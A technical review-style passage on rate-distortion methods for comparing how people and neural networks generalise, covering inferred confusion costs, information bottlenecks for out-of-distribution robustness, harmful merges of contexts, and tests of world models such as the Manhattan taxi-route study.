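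Confusions also don't fully reveal how someone generalises. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) analysed 605,019 judgements about photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. Some people rated how similar two pictures were, while others judged whether an enzyme found in one animal or plant was likely to occur in the other. An exponential curve described both kinds of judgement well, although a quadratic did nearly as well. But the two correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables.

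### From confusions to a curve

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, extended Sims's method to compare people with 18 vision networks. The task was to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dogs, chairs and clocks. The photographs came with 12 families of alteration, including blur, noise, rotation and reduced contrast, at various strengths. The human data came from two published collections with about 83,000 and 85,000 trials. The method has four steps:

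1. For each system and condition, count how often the system gave each answer to each category of picture. This table is the confusion matrix.
2. Find the costs for which an optimal encoder would make the same errors. Frequent confusions get low costs and rare ones get high costs. A prior assumption keeps the costs from becoming extreme.
3. Use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to compute the optimal curve for those costs, over a wide range of compression prices.
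4. Summarise the shape of the curve by its slope, curvature and area.

The curve describes what an ideal encoder with the inferred distortion function would do at other rates; the network itself is never compressed. The rate is measured only from behaviour, as the information that the answers carry about the correct category. It cannot exceed log₂ 16, or 4 bits, but the network's internal states may hold far more information.

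Caglar and colleagues plot rate vertically and distortion horizontally, so on a steep curve each small reduction in distortion takes a lot of extra rate. They define slope as the median of the local slopes along the curve, each of which equals −1/γ when rate is in nats. Curvature is the variance of the local slopes, which is zero for a straight line. They also measure the area under the curve and treat a larger area as a sign of efficiency. They interpret a gentle slope with low curvature as graceful compression, and a steep slope with high curvature as brittle compression that works up to a point and then collapses.

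### People and networks compared

The table compares some of the networks with people tested under the same conditions. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Network | Accuracy compared with humans | Slope as a multiple of the human value | Curvature as a multiple of the human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | +2.5 points* | 1.38 | 1.91 |
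| ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer | +10.4 points | 1.15* | 0.80* |
| BagNet-9, which uses only small patches of the image | −33.9 points | 2.71 | 79 |
| VGG-19, an older standard network | −1.6 points | 1.96 | 2.33 |
| ResNet-50, trained on a distorted set of images | −8.0 points | 1.54 | 1.79 |
| ResNet-50, trained on one kind of distortion | +12.0 points | 1.23* | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, trained on many kinds of distortion | +17.7 points | 1.10* | 0.72 |

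A network can be as accurate as people and still have a differently shaped curve, and CLIP is the clearest example. It was about as accurate as people, but its slope was 38% steeper and its curvature nearly twice as high. Several other networks with near-human accuracy had 1.6 to 3 times the human curvature. After adjusting for accuracy, Caglar and colleagues still found that all six families of newer networks had steeper and more curved trade-offs than people.

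Networks trained on one or many kinds of image distortion were more accurate than people, and their curvature was below the human level. The networks trained on a distorted set of images were closer to people in slope and curvature than the standard networks (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) were, but less accurate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the standard networks also had different architectures.

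A system can look more brittle just because it makes more mistakes, so differences in accuracy may explain much of the overall pattern. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and another 50%, and both spread their errors evenly over the other 15 categories. If we ignore the prior and set γ to 1, the distortion that reproduces these errors is ln(15 × 0.9/0.1), or 4.9, per mistake for the first system and ln 15, or 2.7, for the second. The two curves differ only in the scale of the distortion axis, but this makes the less accurate system's curve 1.8 times as steep at any given rate and the area under it 45% smaller.

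The same effect probably explains why Caglar and colleagues found steeper slopes as noise made the images worse. If the costs stay fixed, the slope should become gentler as information decreases, because the curve is convex. But they inferred new costs from each confusion matrix, and more frequent errors lead to lower inferred costs.

The statistical adjustment assumes that the summaries change linearly with accuracy, so it may not remove all of this effect. That is unlikely to explain CLIP's result, because CLIP was slightly more accurate than people. But the confusion matrices for CLIP and the other newer networks contained fewer trials than the human ones, so many of their cells were empty. Empty cells raise the inferred penalties for some errors and could change the shape of the curve, so a comparison with equal numbers of trials would be fairer.

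### One-way confusions

Shepard's measure, G, combines both directions of a confusion, so it can stay low even when a model wrongly merges a rare context with a common one. Suppose a model treats 90% of seaside resorts as ordinary towns but mistakes only one ordinary town in 10,000 for a resort. G is then 0.03. If the model confused two kinds of town 10% of the time in each direction, G would be 0.11, although the first failure is much worse for people asking about resorts.

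In a follow-up study, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) examined the direction of errors using two measures. Breadth is the share of category pairs in which errors are more common in one direction than in the other, and strength is the average size of the difference in those pairs. People had more biases than the networks, but weaker ones, with a breadth of 71% compared with 54% and a strength of 0.042 compared with 0.141.

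The networks' errors tended to fall into a few categories, which changed with the distortion. ResNet-152, for example, answered "dog" too often under one distortion, and "bottle", "chair" or "clock" under another. Training on one or many kinds of distortion reduced strength to between 0.025 and 0.030, below the human level, but breadth stayed at 50–58%. These networks resembled humans on a single score for overall asymmetry, although the pattern of their errors was different.

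Breadth depends on the amount of data, because rare errors may not appear in a small number of trials. When Caglar and colleagues reduced the pooled human data to the number of trials from one person, breadth fell to about 33%. In a comparison with 15 newer networks, breadth was 92% for people and 45–72% for the families of networks, but there were about four times as many human trials per category. The difference in strength is more reliable, because every person they analysed separately had a strength of 0.043 or less, compared with at least 0.121 for the standard networks.

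They also found that errors were concentrated in a test with 1,000 categories. The networks' errors on each category were spread over the equivalent of 4 to 24 others, compared with about 46 in simulated data with the same number of errors and only weak biases.

Caglar and colleagues simulated how the pattern of errors could affect the curve, using artificial cost matrices with either weak one-way biases across many pairs or strong biases towards a few categories. Increasing the weak, widespread biases enlarged the area under the curve, while increasing the concentrated ones reduced it. Both effects remained after they adjusted for accuracy. In the real data, however, most links between one-way errors and the three summaries disappeared after that adjustment.

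The simulations also exposed a weakness in the method. Caglar and colleagues knew the true costs, so they could check the inferred costs against them. The correlation between true and inferred one-way costs reached 0.44 at best for widespread biases, but stayed near zero for concentrated ones however many trials they simulated. A network that merges a rare category with a common one would produce a concentrated bias, because it would keep giving the common answer. The inferred costs are therefore least reliable for this kind of error, which matters most here. Breadth and strength avoid the problem because they come directly from the confusion matrix.

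### Does a steep, abrupt curve mean over-generalisation?

Sims's formula suggests the opposite for slope. A steeper slope means a smaller γ, which makes generalisation fall faster as the cost of an error rises. For a given set of costs, a steep slope therefore goes with narrow generalisation. Experiments on learned fear show the same relationship in people. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* classes people as "Overgeneralizers" if their response to the most different stimulus is at least 70% of their response to the original. They made up 5% of participants in one experiment and 7.5% in another, and their responses declined exceptionally gradually as stimuli became less like the original.

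Caglar and colleagues also tested ten untrained networks with random weights. Eight of them gave the same answer to every picture in a condition, merging all 16 categories. Their slopes were close to zero, the gentlest possible, but their curvature was thousands of times higher than people's, so the two supposed signs of brittleness conflicted.

Curvature also depends on the range of weights the analyst gives to compression, because each weight sets the slope at one point on the curve and curvature is the variance of those slopes. In the follow-up, changing this range altered curvature by up to four orders of magnitude, although the ranking of the systems stayed similar. "Nearly twice the human curvature" therefore applies only to the range used. High curvature went with a sudden loss of accuracy when Caglar and colleagues made images noisier or blurrier, but the relationship reversed when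 they reduced contrast or scrambled the phase of the image.

A deeper problem is that the method is circular. It infers the distortion measure from the same errors it is supposed to judge, and almost any system is optimal under some measure. If a network usually labels wolves as dogs, the method infers that this mistake is minor, so the mistake adds little distortion to the resulting curve. Using the same prior for every system puts the inferred penalties on a common scale, but it cannot identify which mistakes would hurt a user.

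Distorted images are also a poor substitute for new contexts. Blur and noise remove information before the image reaches the network, so even a network that kept every useful distinction would make more mistakes. In an unfamiliar context, the input can be clear. For example, a description may state that a town is a seaside resort, and the model may still apply the rule for ordinary towns. How well a network copes with noise therefore doesn't establish whether it has merged contexts such as these.

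A merge can also leave the curve smooth. For the Sunday shops, the best soft code loses nearly all its information about resorts as the weight on compression rises from 0.25 to 0.37. Over that range, the slope of rate against average distortion changes only from −4 to −2.7, so the curve has no sudden bend.

The vision data would be even less likely to reveal a rare merge. Suppose 1% of the boats in the test pictures are amphibious vehicles, and a network labels all of them as cars. The pooled data for the newer networks had about 77 trials per category, so we would expect less than one such picture. Even with a thousand times as many trials, the merge would add only one percentage point to the rate at which the network mistakes boats for cars. If the network instead merged amphibious vehicles with other boats, and the correct label for both were "boat", the matrix would not show the merge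 at all, even if the difference mattered in another task.

A more direct test would measure generalisation and identification separately. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, in *Bound by semanticity*, prove that any model whose representations can compare items only up to a limited distance must trade the probability of generalising correctly against the probability of identifying items correctly. An over-generalising network should do badly at identification, and we could detect this without inferring costs.

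### The check against internal representations

Caglar and colleagues partly answer the charge of circularity by comparing the curves with the networks' internal activations, which they did not use to infer the costs. They used 15 networks and 31 combinations of distortion and strength. They averaged the activations over all the pictures in each category, then measured how much these averages differed between every pair of categories.

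If the inferred costs reflect the network's internal organisation, categories that are costly to confuse should have very different activations. This was true on average, but only slightly, with the median rank correlation rising from 0.04 in early layers to 0.09 in the final one. The link is probably real, since all 15 networks had a positive correlation in the next-to-last layer, but it is far too weak to be used to identify which categories a network has merged.

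Caglar and colleagues then tested the three summaries: slope, curvature and area. As the distortion became stronger, all three changed along with the average difference between categories. Accuracy also changed, so they adjusted for it. After this adjustment, the correlation for area in the next-to-last layer was still 0.41, while those for slope and curvature fell to −0.04 and 0.04. According to the main text, the adjusted correlation for area appears only in the last two layers, but a supplementary table shows it in the middle layers too.

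This check supports using area as a rough indicator of how far apart a network keeps its categories, but not slope or curvature, which make a curve look steep or abrupt. In practice, area adds little information beyond accuracy, since the correlation between the two was 0.92 for noise and similar distortions and 0.96 for changes to contrast or phase.

Averaging over categories can also hide a single merge. With 16 categories there are 120 pairs, so if a network gave two typical categories identical activations, the average difference would fall by less than 1%. At the other extreme, the untrained networks had a mean area of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for people, even though most of them gave every picture the same label. Caglar and colleagues attribute the wide variation in the untrained networks' areas to which label each network happened to give.

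The check also used categories that were equally common, so Caglar and colleagues leave open how stable the three summaries would be if some were much rarer than others.

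## When compression helps and harms in unfamiliar contexts

A deployed network encounters situations that were not in its training data. Merging a new situation with a familiar one can help or harm, and the network's rate and its distortion on the training data can be the same in both cases.

### Why dropping detail can help

A detailed code gives a network more ways to memorise its training examples. For example, a classifier that keeps the background of every photograph could learn that the one with a fence in the corner shows a cat, which won't help with the next photograph. Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Brain Consolidates*, use this idea to explain why brains might simplify memories during sleep. They start from a bound on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Leaving out constants and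 logarithmic factors, the gap is at most

√( [ I(X;X̂|Y) + C ] / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, and C is the information that the encoder's weights hold about the particular training set. I(X;X̂|Y) is the information the code holds about the input beyond what can be learned from the target Y. For an encoder that sees only the input, it equals I(X;X̂) − I(X̂;Y). Dropping details unrelated to the target therefore tightens the bound. In the digit network of Kolchinsky and colleagues, for example, compression removed nearly all of the 5.7 nats that did not help to identify the digit.

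A tighter bound on the generalisation gap does not guarantee a smaller gap, and some networks generalise well without compressing. These bounds also assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, so they give no guarantee for unfamiliar contexts.

### A bottleneck in a recurrent network

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested unfamiliar contexts directly. They simulated six systems that each trace a path in three dimensions, using three for training, including the chaotic Lorenz and Rössler systems, and holding out the other three. They then placed each path at a random orientation in a ten-dimensional space and added noise. At each time step, the network received the ten coordinates and had to predict their next values.

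The input passed through a "reservoir" of 500 units with fixed random connections, then a linear bottleneck layer, then a linear readout that produced the prediction. With the bottleneck, the network predicted both the training systems at new orientations and the three systems it had never seen, with about the same error on each test. Without it, the network had a low error on the training data but failed both tests.

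As Rajpal and Goodman widened the layer, the error fell to a minimum at ten units and then rose slightly. The codes still varied along only about three dimensions, like the original systems, so the network's description was compact even when the layer had room for a larger one.

Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for generalisation in this task. However, a layer of ten units does not restrict what this network can compute, because the readout has ten outputs and any linear map from 500 units to ten outputs can pass through ten units unchanged. The benefit therefore probably came from how they trained the layer, by gradient descent on many random orientations. Without the layer, the network presumably had only its readout to train, which they fitted by a form of least squares.

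A layer with fewer than ten units restricts the network, and it made the predictions worse, as we would expect from the geometry. With three units, all the predictions lie in a single three-dimensional slice of the space, but a randomly oriented path has on average only 30% of its variance in that slice.

The experiment is good evidence that learning a compact description can help in new contexts, but weak evidence that limiting the rate does. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network could generalise this well without a compressed representation. All six systems shared the structure the network had to discover. Testing the network on a system that moved in five dimensions might have shown whether the compact description could also mislead it.

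### Acquired equivalence

People transfer what they learn between things that have had the same consequences, even if the things look different. Psychologists call this acquired equivalence. In a typical experiment, people learn that two faces both go with a blue fish, and then that the first face also goes with a red fish. When asked about the second face, they tend to choose the red fish for it too.

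Fang (2022), in *Learning generalizable representations through compression*, explains this with rate-distortion theory. Fang built a reinforcement learner, a model that learns from rewards, and had it compress stimuli using a method derived from the theory. The model reproduced people's transfer between stimuli with the same function. It also did reasonably well in an extended experiment that varied how alike the stimuli looked. Fang and Sims (2025), in *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding*, propose adding such compression to the standard theory of reinforcement learning. According to the preprint, *Learning generalizable representations through efficient coding*, a learner that seeks reward with the simplest necessary representations will sort stimuli into fewer internal states.

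Distinguishing two equally common stimuli takes 0.69 nats. If they have always had the same consequences, distinguishing them earns no extra reward, so the best code merges them whenever compression is given any positive weight. When the learner later discovers something new about one of them, it attaches that fact to the shared code, so the fact transfers to the other.

When two stimuli share a code, a new fact learned about one may be wrong for the other. Suppose a model has learned that most shops open on Sundays in both seaside and ski resorts, and has given the two kinds of resort a single code. If it then learns that shops in seaside resorts raise their prices in the school holidays, it will expect the same of shops in ski resorts, probably correctly, but it will be wrong if it makes the same inference after learning that seaside shops close for the winter. The earlier data supported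 merging the resorts equally well in both cases.

### Removing misleading features

Compression might also keep a network from relying on features that predict the answer in training but not in use. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, a network can learn to recognise the background instead of the animal, and it will misclassify a cow in a desert.

One remedy is to collect data from several environments, such as different regions, and keep only features that have the same relation to the label in all of them. A representation passes this test if the same classifier built on it is optimal in every environment. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that a misleading feature can pass the test, and that adding a bottleneck can remove that feature.

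Their simplest example has two features, which we can call shape and background. Shape is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and always gives the right answer. Background is 1 for grass and 0 for sand, and agrees with shape in, say, 90% of photographs. One possible classifier adds half the background value to the shape value and answers "cow" if the total is above 0.75. It makes no mistakes in training, whatever the share of cows on grass, so it passes the invariance test. But if a camel stands in front of a much greener background than any in training, with a value of 2, the total is 1 and the classifier answers "cow".

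The bottleneck selects features by their rate. Keeping both shape and background takes 1.02 nats, while keeping either one alone takes 0.69. Keeping only the background gives the wrong answer for 10% of the photographs, so keeping only the shape is the lowest-rate code without errors.

In another of their examples, the label depends on two reliable features together, plus some noise. Recording both takes 1.39 nats, while a single misleading feature takes 0.69 nats and predicts the noisy label better. The bottleneck alone would keep the misleading feature, but the invariance test rules it out because the feature's accuracy varies between environments. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two methods by choosing the lowest-entropy representation among the accurate ones that pass the invariance test.

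They prove that this works for classification when the reliable features contain everything the input reveals about the label, under these assumptions:

- A linear boundary in the reliable features determines the label, apart from random errors at a constant rate.
- In training, the reliable features stay within a limited range and never come arbitrarily close to the boundary.
- Every value of the reliable features that occurs in use also occurred in training.
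- In training, the misleading features are a linear function of the reliable ones plus noise.

The last assumption explains why the bottleneck helps. The noise adds entropy, so a classifier that gives any weight to the misleading features has a higher rate than one that ignores them. The third assumption limits how unfamiliar the new contexts can be. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success without some such limit. If the training examples leave a gap around the true boundary, a slightly tilted boundary fits them equally well but classifies some other examples differently.

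In their experiments, they penalised the variance of the representation as a practical substitute for its entropy. The table gives the accuracy on data in which the misleading relation had changed:

| Test | Ordinary training | With a bottleneck | With invariance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, where colour adds nothing to shape | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, where colour adds information in training | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
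| Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO, a set of everyday photographs | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The bottleneck did better than ordinary training in all four tests. Adding invariance helped greatly in the second test, where it is needed in theory, but lowered accuracy on both sets of photographs.

### When the misleading feature is simpler

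The bottleneck favours whichever feature takes the fewest bits to record, which may be the misleading one. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example in which the combined method fails completely. The reliable feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and its sign determines the class. The misleading feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other in the first training environment, and +0.5 and −0.5 in the second.

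The sign of the misleading feature always predicts the right class in both environments, so it passes the invariance test. Recording this sign takes 0.69 nats, compared with 1.79 for the reliable feature, so the method keeps the misleading feature and drops the reliable one. In a third environment, the misleading feature has the opposite sign, so every prediction is wrong.

This example uses linear representations, which cannot reduce the reliable feature to its sign. An encoder that could do so would need 0.69 nats for either feature. The two codes would then have the same rate and distortion on the training data, and so occupy the same point on a rate-distortion graph, even though in the third environment one would always be right and the other always wrong.

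Deng and Jia prove that the combined method fails whenever the misleading features have lower entropy than the reliable ones and a linear boundary in the misleading features separates the classes across all the training environments. The second condition is easy to meet when there are many misleading features. In one case they analyse, it probably holds if the number of environments is less than half the number of misleading features. If the misleading features were 1,000 numbers describing an image's background, the condition would probably still hold with 400 environments.

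One remedy uses information from outside the training data. The bottleneck first selects some features. The algorithm then makes two versions of an example by changing those features drastically in opposite directions, and a person labels both. If the labels are the same, the features do not determine the class, so the algorithm removes them and starts again.

This method reached 60% accuracy on coloured digits when the relation between digit and colour was reversed in testing. The bottleneck with invariance reached 44%, and the bottleneck alone reached 10%. Ahuja and colleagues had measured 68% and 50% for the latter two methods on a similar test, so the results seem to depend heavily on the details of training.

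### Why no curve from the training data can reveal a harmful merge

Suppose ordinary towns and seaside resorts are equally common, and every training question is about weekdays, when shops in both kinds of town keep the same hours. Once the model is in use, people also ask about Sundays, when 10% of shops open in ordinary towns and 90% in resorts. The following argument shows that no curve from the training data can warn of the problem:

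1. On weekday questions, both kinds of town call for the same predictions. A code that merges them has a rate of zero and no excess loss. No code can do better, so the merged code lies exactly on the optimal curve for the training data.
2. A code that separates the towns also has no excess loss, but its rate is 0.69 nats. Judged by the training data, those 0.69 nats are wasted.
3. On Sunday questions, the merged code has to give the same prediction for both kinds of town. The best it can do is 50%, which adds 0.37 nats of loss and lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%.
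4. Now imagine a second world, identical except that only 10% of resort shops open on Sundays. Here the merge is harmless. But the training data contain no Sunday questions, so they have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does any curve that an analyst computes from them. The curve therefore cannot show which world the model is in.

The argument applies to any other calculation from the training data, and to a held-out test set from the same source. It also applies to the network itself, since training would produce the same network in both worlds. Examining the network could show that it has merged the towns, but finding out whether the merge is harmful requires information about Sundays.

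Dalla Riva proves a general lower bound on excess loss in deployment. It applies when the lowest-rate code with no excess loss in training merges two states that require different predictions in deployment. The excess loss is then at least the combined share of the two states times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their predictions, averaged over the deployment questions. If a tenth of the questions are about Sundays, the bound is 1 × 0.1 × 0.368, or 0.037 nats.

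The actual loss may be higher, because training does not determine how the model will answer kinds of questions that were not in its training data. Dalla Riva points out that two decoders can have the same optimal training loss and answer such questions differently. If the model applied the resort rule in every town, its extra loss on Sunday questions would be 0.88 nats instead of 0.37.

A real network might still distinguish between the towns, since doing so does not increase the training loss and ordinary training has no explicit penalty on rate. Its measured rate would then be above the minimum. But useless details could also raise the rate, so a high rate would not show that the network had kept this distinction.

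### Tests on small transformers

Dalla Riva trained very small transformers on English, French and German. Their loss was higher on Italian and Finnish than on the training languages, and higher still on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval text in an undeciphered script, which he gave to the models in a standard transcription into Latin letters. Disagreement between separately trained models increased in the same order.

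The higher loss is only weak evidence of merging. A model could represent Italian and French entirely separately and still predict Italian badly because it never learned the language. The growing disagreement fits the theory better, since training doesn't determine the answers to unfamiliar prompts.

His experiment with Lisp code is closer to the towns example because he controlled whether the training data contained the distinction. When he restored the brackets in just 10% of the code, the difference in loss between shuffled and valid code rose from −0.002 to 0.46.

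In a second version, he added a label to some of the training code to show whether its brackets balanced. The loss on these labels fell from 25.6 when no training code had a label to 0.19 when all of it did. Much of the initial loss probably arose because the models had never seen the labels, so the first version is better evidence about the distinction itself.

### How much new data rescues a distinction

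Developers can restore a missing distinction by adding data in which it matters. Dalla Riva works out how much they need. He measures how far apart two states are by the squared Hellinger distance between the correct predictions for them, averaged over the questions in the data:

H²(P,Q) = ½ Σ ( √P(y) − √Q(y) )²

This is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If the average is s₀ in the old data and s₁ in the new data, and the new data make up a share α of the mixture, the average for the mixture is

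s = (1 − α)s₀ + αs₁

Suppose training preserves a distinction only if s is above some threshold t, and that the old data fall short of t while the new data exceed it. The new data then rescue the distinction when their share is larger than

α* = (t − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

For Sunday opening, the distance between the predictions is 0.4. The old data contain no Sunday questions, so s₀ is 0. If t is 0.01 and all the new questions are about Sundays, α* is 2.5%. If only one new question in ten is about Sundays, s₁ falls to 0.04 and α* rises to 25%. If only one in fifty is, s₁ is 0.008, and no amount of the new data is enough.

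The value of t for a real network is unknown. For a learner that minimises loss plus γ times rate, the split-versus-merge theorem supplies the threshold instead. If the old data never test the distinction, the required share of Sunday questions is γ divided by the critical price for data that consist only of Sunday questions:

| Share of resorts among towns | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
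| 50% | 2% | 9% | 19% |
| 1% | 3% | 16% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 23% | 45% |

The required share rises slowly as resorts become rarer, for the same reason that the critical price falls slowly. In the Lisp experiment, 10% of the code was enough for a large effect, so any threshold there was probably lower.

These figures assume that the new data include Sunday questions about both kinds of town. If all the Sunday questions were about resorts, a merged code could give "yes" a probability of 90% everywhere with no extra training loss. Training would not reward separating the two kinds of town, and the model would be wrong about most shops in ordinary ones. A developer who collects examples of a failure therefore also needs examples of the same question in contexts where the old answer is right.

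New data can also weaken older distinctions. Dalla Riva proves that adding data never makes two previously distinct states exactly equivalent, as long as some of the old data remain. But if the new data do not test an old distinction, the average distance between the two states is multiplied by 1 − α, where α is the new data's share of the mixture. A distance of 0.012 would fall below a threshold of 0.01 once the new data made up more than about 17% of the mixture. Tests that a model passed before further training are therefore worth repeating afterwards.

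### Choosing test contexts

An analyst does better to choose test contexts by starting from the system's intended use than by looking for differences within the training data, because the second method misses contexts that training never separated. For each question the system will have to answer, the analyst can list the facts that would change the right answer, then check whether the training data include that question both when each fact holds and when it doesn't. In the example, this check would show that the data include both kinds of town but no Sunday questions.

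The tests can then come in pairs that ask the same question and differ only in context. A model that has merged ordinary towns and resorts will give the same answer about Sundays in both, whichever rule it has learned. Testing only resorts could miss this, because a model that applied the resort rule everywhere would do well.

A test for misleading features needs examples in which the features point to different labels, such as a photograph of a cow on sand. If a tenth of the training photographs already show such combinations, some can go into the test set. If none do, as in Deng and Jia's example, someone has to find or create them.

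When there are too many pairs of contexts to test, Dalla Riva's lower bound suggests starting with pairs that are common in use, require very different predictions and come up in many questions. Where some errors are much worse than others, the analyst can use the expected loss from confusing the two contexts instead of the divergence between their predictions.

Rate-distortion curves are more informative when the distortion includes these questions. In the example, the training curve is flat at zero. If a tenth of the test questions are about Sundays, the new curve starts at an excess loss of 0.037 nats and reaches zero only at a rate of 0.69 nats.

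Test results can also influence later training. Dalla Riva simulated a population of training recipes that differed in how much of their Lisp code had brackets. Recipes whose models were better at telling valid code from shuffled code were more likely to be copied into the next generation. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets rose from 47% to 89%, although no model trained on the test. Such selection can preserve a distinction that training on the original data hardly rewards, if the tests include it.

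## Checking which contexts a world model has merged

A rate-distortion curve can suggest that a network has merged two contexts, but confirming this requires tests on the contexts themselves. These tests are easiest to interpret in an artificial world with known rules, such as a board game or a street map, because the experimenter can list every state in advance. The experimenter can then check whether the network's world model separates the same states. The world model consists of the internal states the network uses to predict what follows and the rules by which those states change.

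### When two histories lead to the same state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, define states without looking inside the network. They consider worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules (deterministic finite automata). Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are valid after both, and to different states otherwise. This idea comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem of the 1950s.

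For example, a lift might start on floor 1 of a four-floor building and move one floor at a time. The histories "up" and "up, up, down" both end on floor 2, so the same sequences of moves are possible after each. The history "up, up" ends on floor 3. The next move can be up or down from either floor, so testing only the next move cannot distinguish them. Testing the continuation "up, up" can, because it is valid from floor 2 but not from floor 3, which has only one floor above it.

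A model can predict valid next moves almost perfectly without tracking the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four on a board with 1,000 rows, where play continues until every column is full. A model that always gives the seven columns equal probability predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states.

### The compression and distinction tests

Both tests compare the continuations a model accepts with those that are valid. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1%.

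The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. A single disagreement fails the pair. The score, called compression precision, is the average share of pairs that pass.

The distinction test takes two histories, s and s′, that lead to different states. Let B be the set of shortest separating continuations: each is valid after s but not after s′, and becomes invalid after s′ only at its last step. Let B_m be the set that separates the histories according to the model. The test gives two scores:

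recall = share of B that the model accepts after s and rejects after s′

precision = share of B_m that is really valid after s and invalid after s′

A low compression score means that the model separates histories it should merge. Over-generalisation is the opposite error: the model merges different states, which lowers distinction recall.

Suppose a model of the lift records only whether it is at the bottom, at the top or in between. The model passes the compression test on floor 2, because "up" and "up, up, down" both leave the lift in between. For floors 2 and 3, the only separating continuation of three moves or fewer is "up, up". The model has to treat "up, up" the same way from both floors, so its recall is 0.

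Another model might count upward moves and ignore downward ones. It would place the lift on floor 2 after "up" but on floor 3 after "up, up, down", though both end on floor 2, so it would fail the compression test. It would also give "up, up, down" the same code as "up, up", which ends on floor 3. So a network can split one state and merge part of it with another.

Low recall can also occur without a merge. A model that gave "up, up" less than 1% probability everywhere would score 0 even if its code recorded the floor.

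### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The models learned turn-by-turn directions on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. There were three sets of training routes: shortest paths between the start and end points of taxi rides, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. Each state combined the current intersection with the destination.

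| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The probe is a linear classifier used to predict the current intersection from the network's last layer. All three models seemed to have learned the map when judged by the probe and by whether their next turns were legal. The other tests showed that the models often treated two routes to the same state differently, and that those trained on shortest paths also missed most of the distinctions they should have made.

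The low recall of those two models may exaggerate the problem. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would reject many valid continuations without having merged anything. This doesn't explain the low compression scores, because the shortest way onward rarely depends on how the taxi reached an intersection. But those scores also count a drop in probability from just above 1% to just below it as a disagreement.

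The faults mattered when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones and let it continue from there. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes with half its turns replaced, even though it failed half of the compression tests. For handling detours, telling different states apart seems to matter more than recognising equal ones.

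They found a similar contrast in the board game Othello, where a model trained on tournament games did badly on both tests and one trained on synthetic games did well. Large language models of the time also scored poorly on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56.

### Distinctions that the code holds but the output ignores

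The shortest-path model's scores show why a behavioural test cannot confirm a merge by itself. A linear probe found the current intersection 91% of the time, so the network's code still held most of the information about location. The readout, the part of the network that turns the code into predictions, did not use it consistently. This is Dalla Riva's "decoding gap", or readout gap. In his decomposition,

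loss = unavoidable loss + loss from merging + readout gap

An analyst can measure the readout gap by freezing the code and training a new decoder on it. In the Sunday shops example, suppose a network's loss in resorts is 2.01 nats and the unavoidable loss is 0.325 nats. If a new decoder lowers the loss to 0.40 nats without worsening predictions for ordinary towns, merging accounts for at most 0.075 nats of the loss in resorts, and the readout gap is at least 1.61 nats.

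The new decoder may fail because it is too weak, so it is worth trying a larger one before concluding that the code has merged the contexts. Matching responses to prompts can't prove a merge either, however many there are, although one clear difference in the network's responses disproves it. If 300 randomly chosen prompts show no difference, one can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of such prompts would show one.

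A model's code can score better while its output scores worse. In a rerun of the shortest-path experiment, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*) trained some models to predict the next eight tokens instead of one. The probe's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 96.4%, but distinction recall fell from 0.210 to 0.182 and distinction precision from 0.357 to 0.293. Compression precision hardly changed.

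Zhong and colleagues explain that training a model to predict later tokens can blur distinctions, because it pulls together the codes of histories that lead to the same future, even if they require different next steps. They trained a tiny linear model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurred in the data. An extra loss that tied predictions to the network's later internal states raised compression precision on the taxi routes to 0.143, but distinction precision stayed below the ordinary model's.

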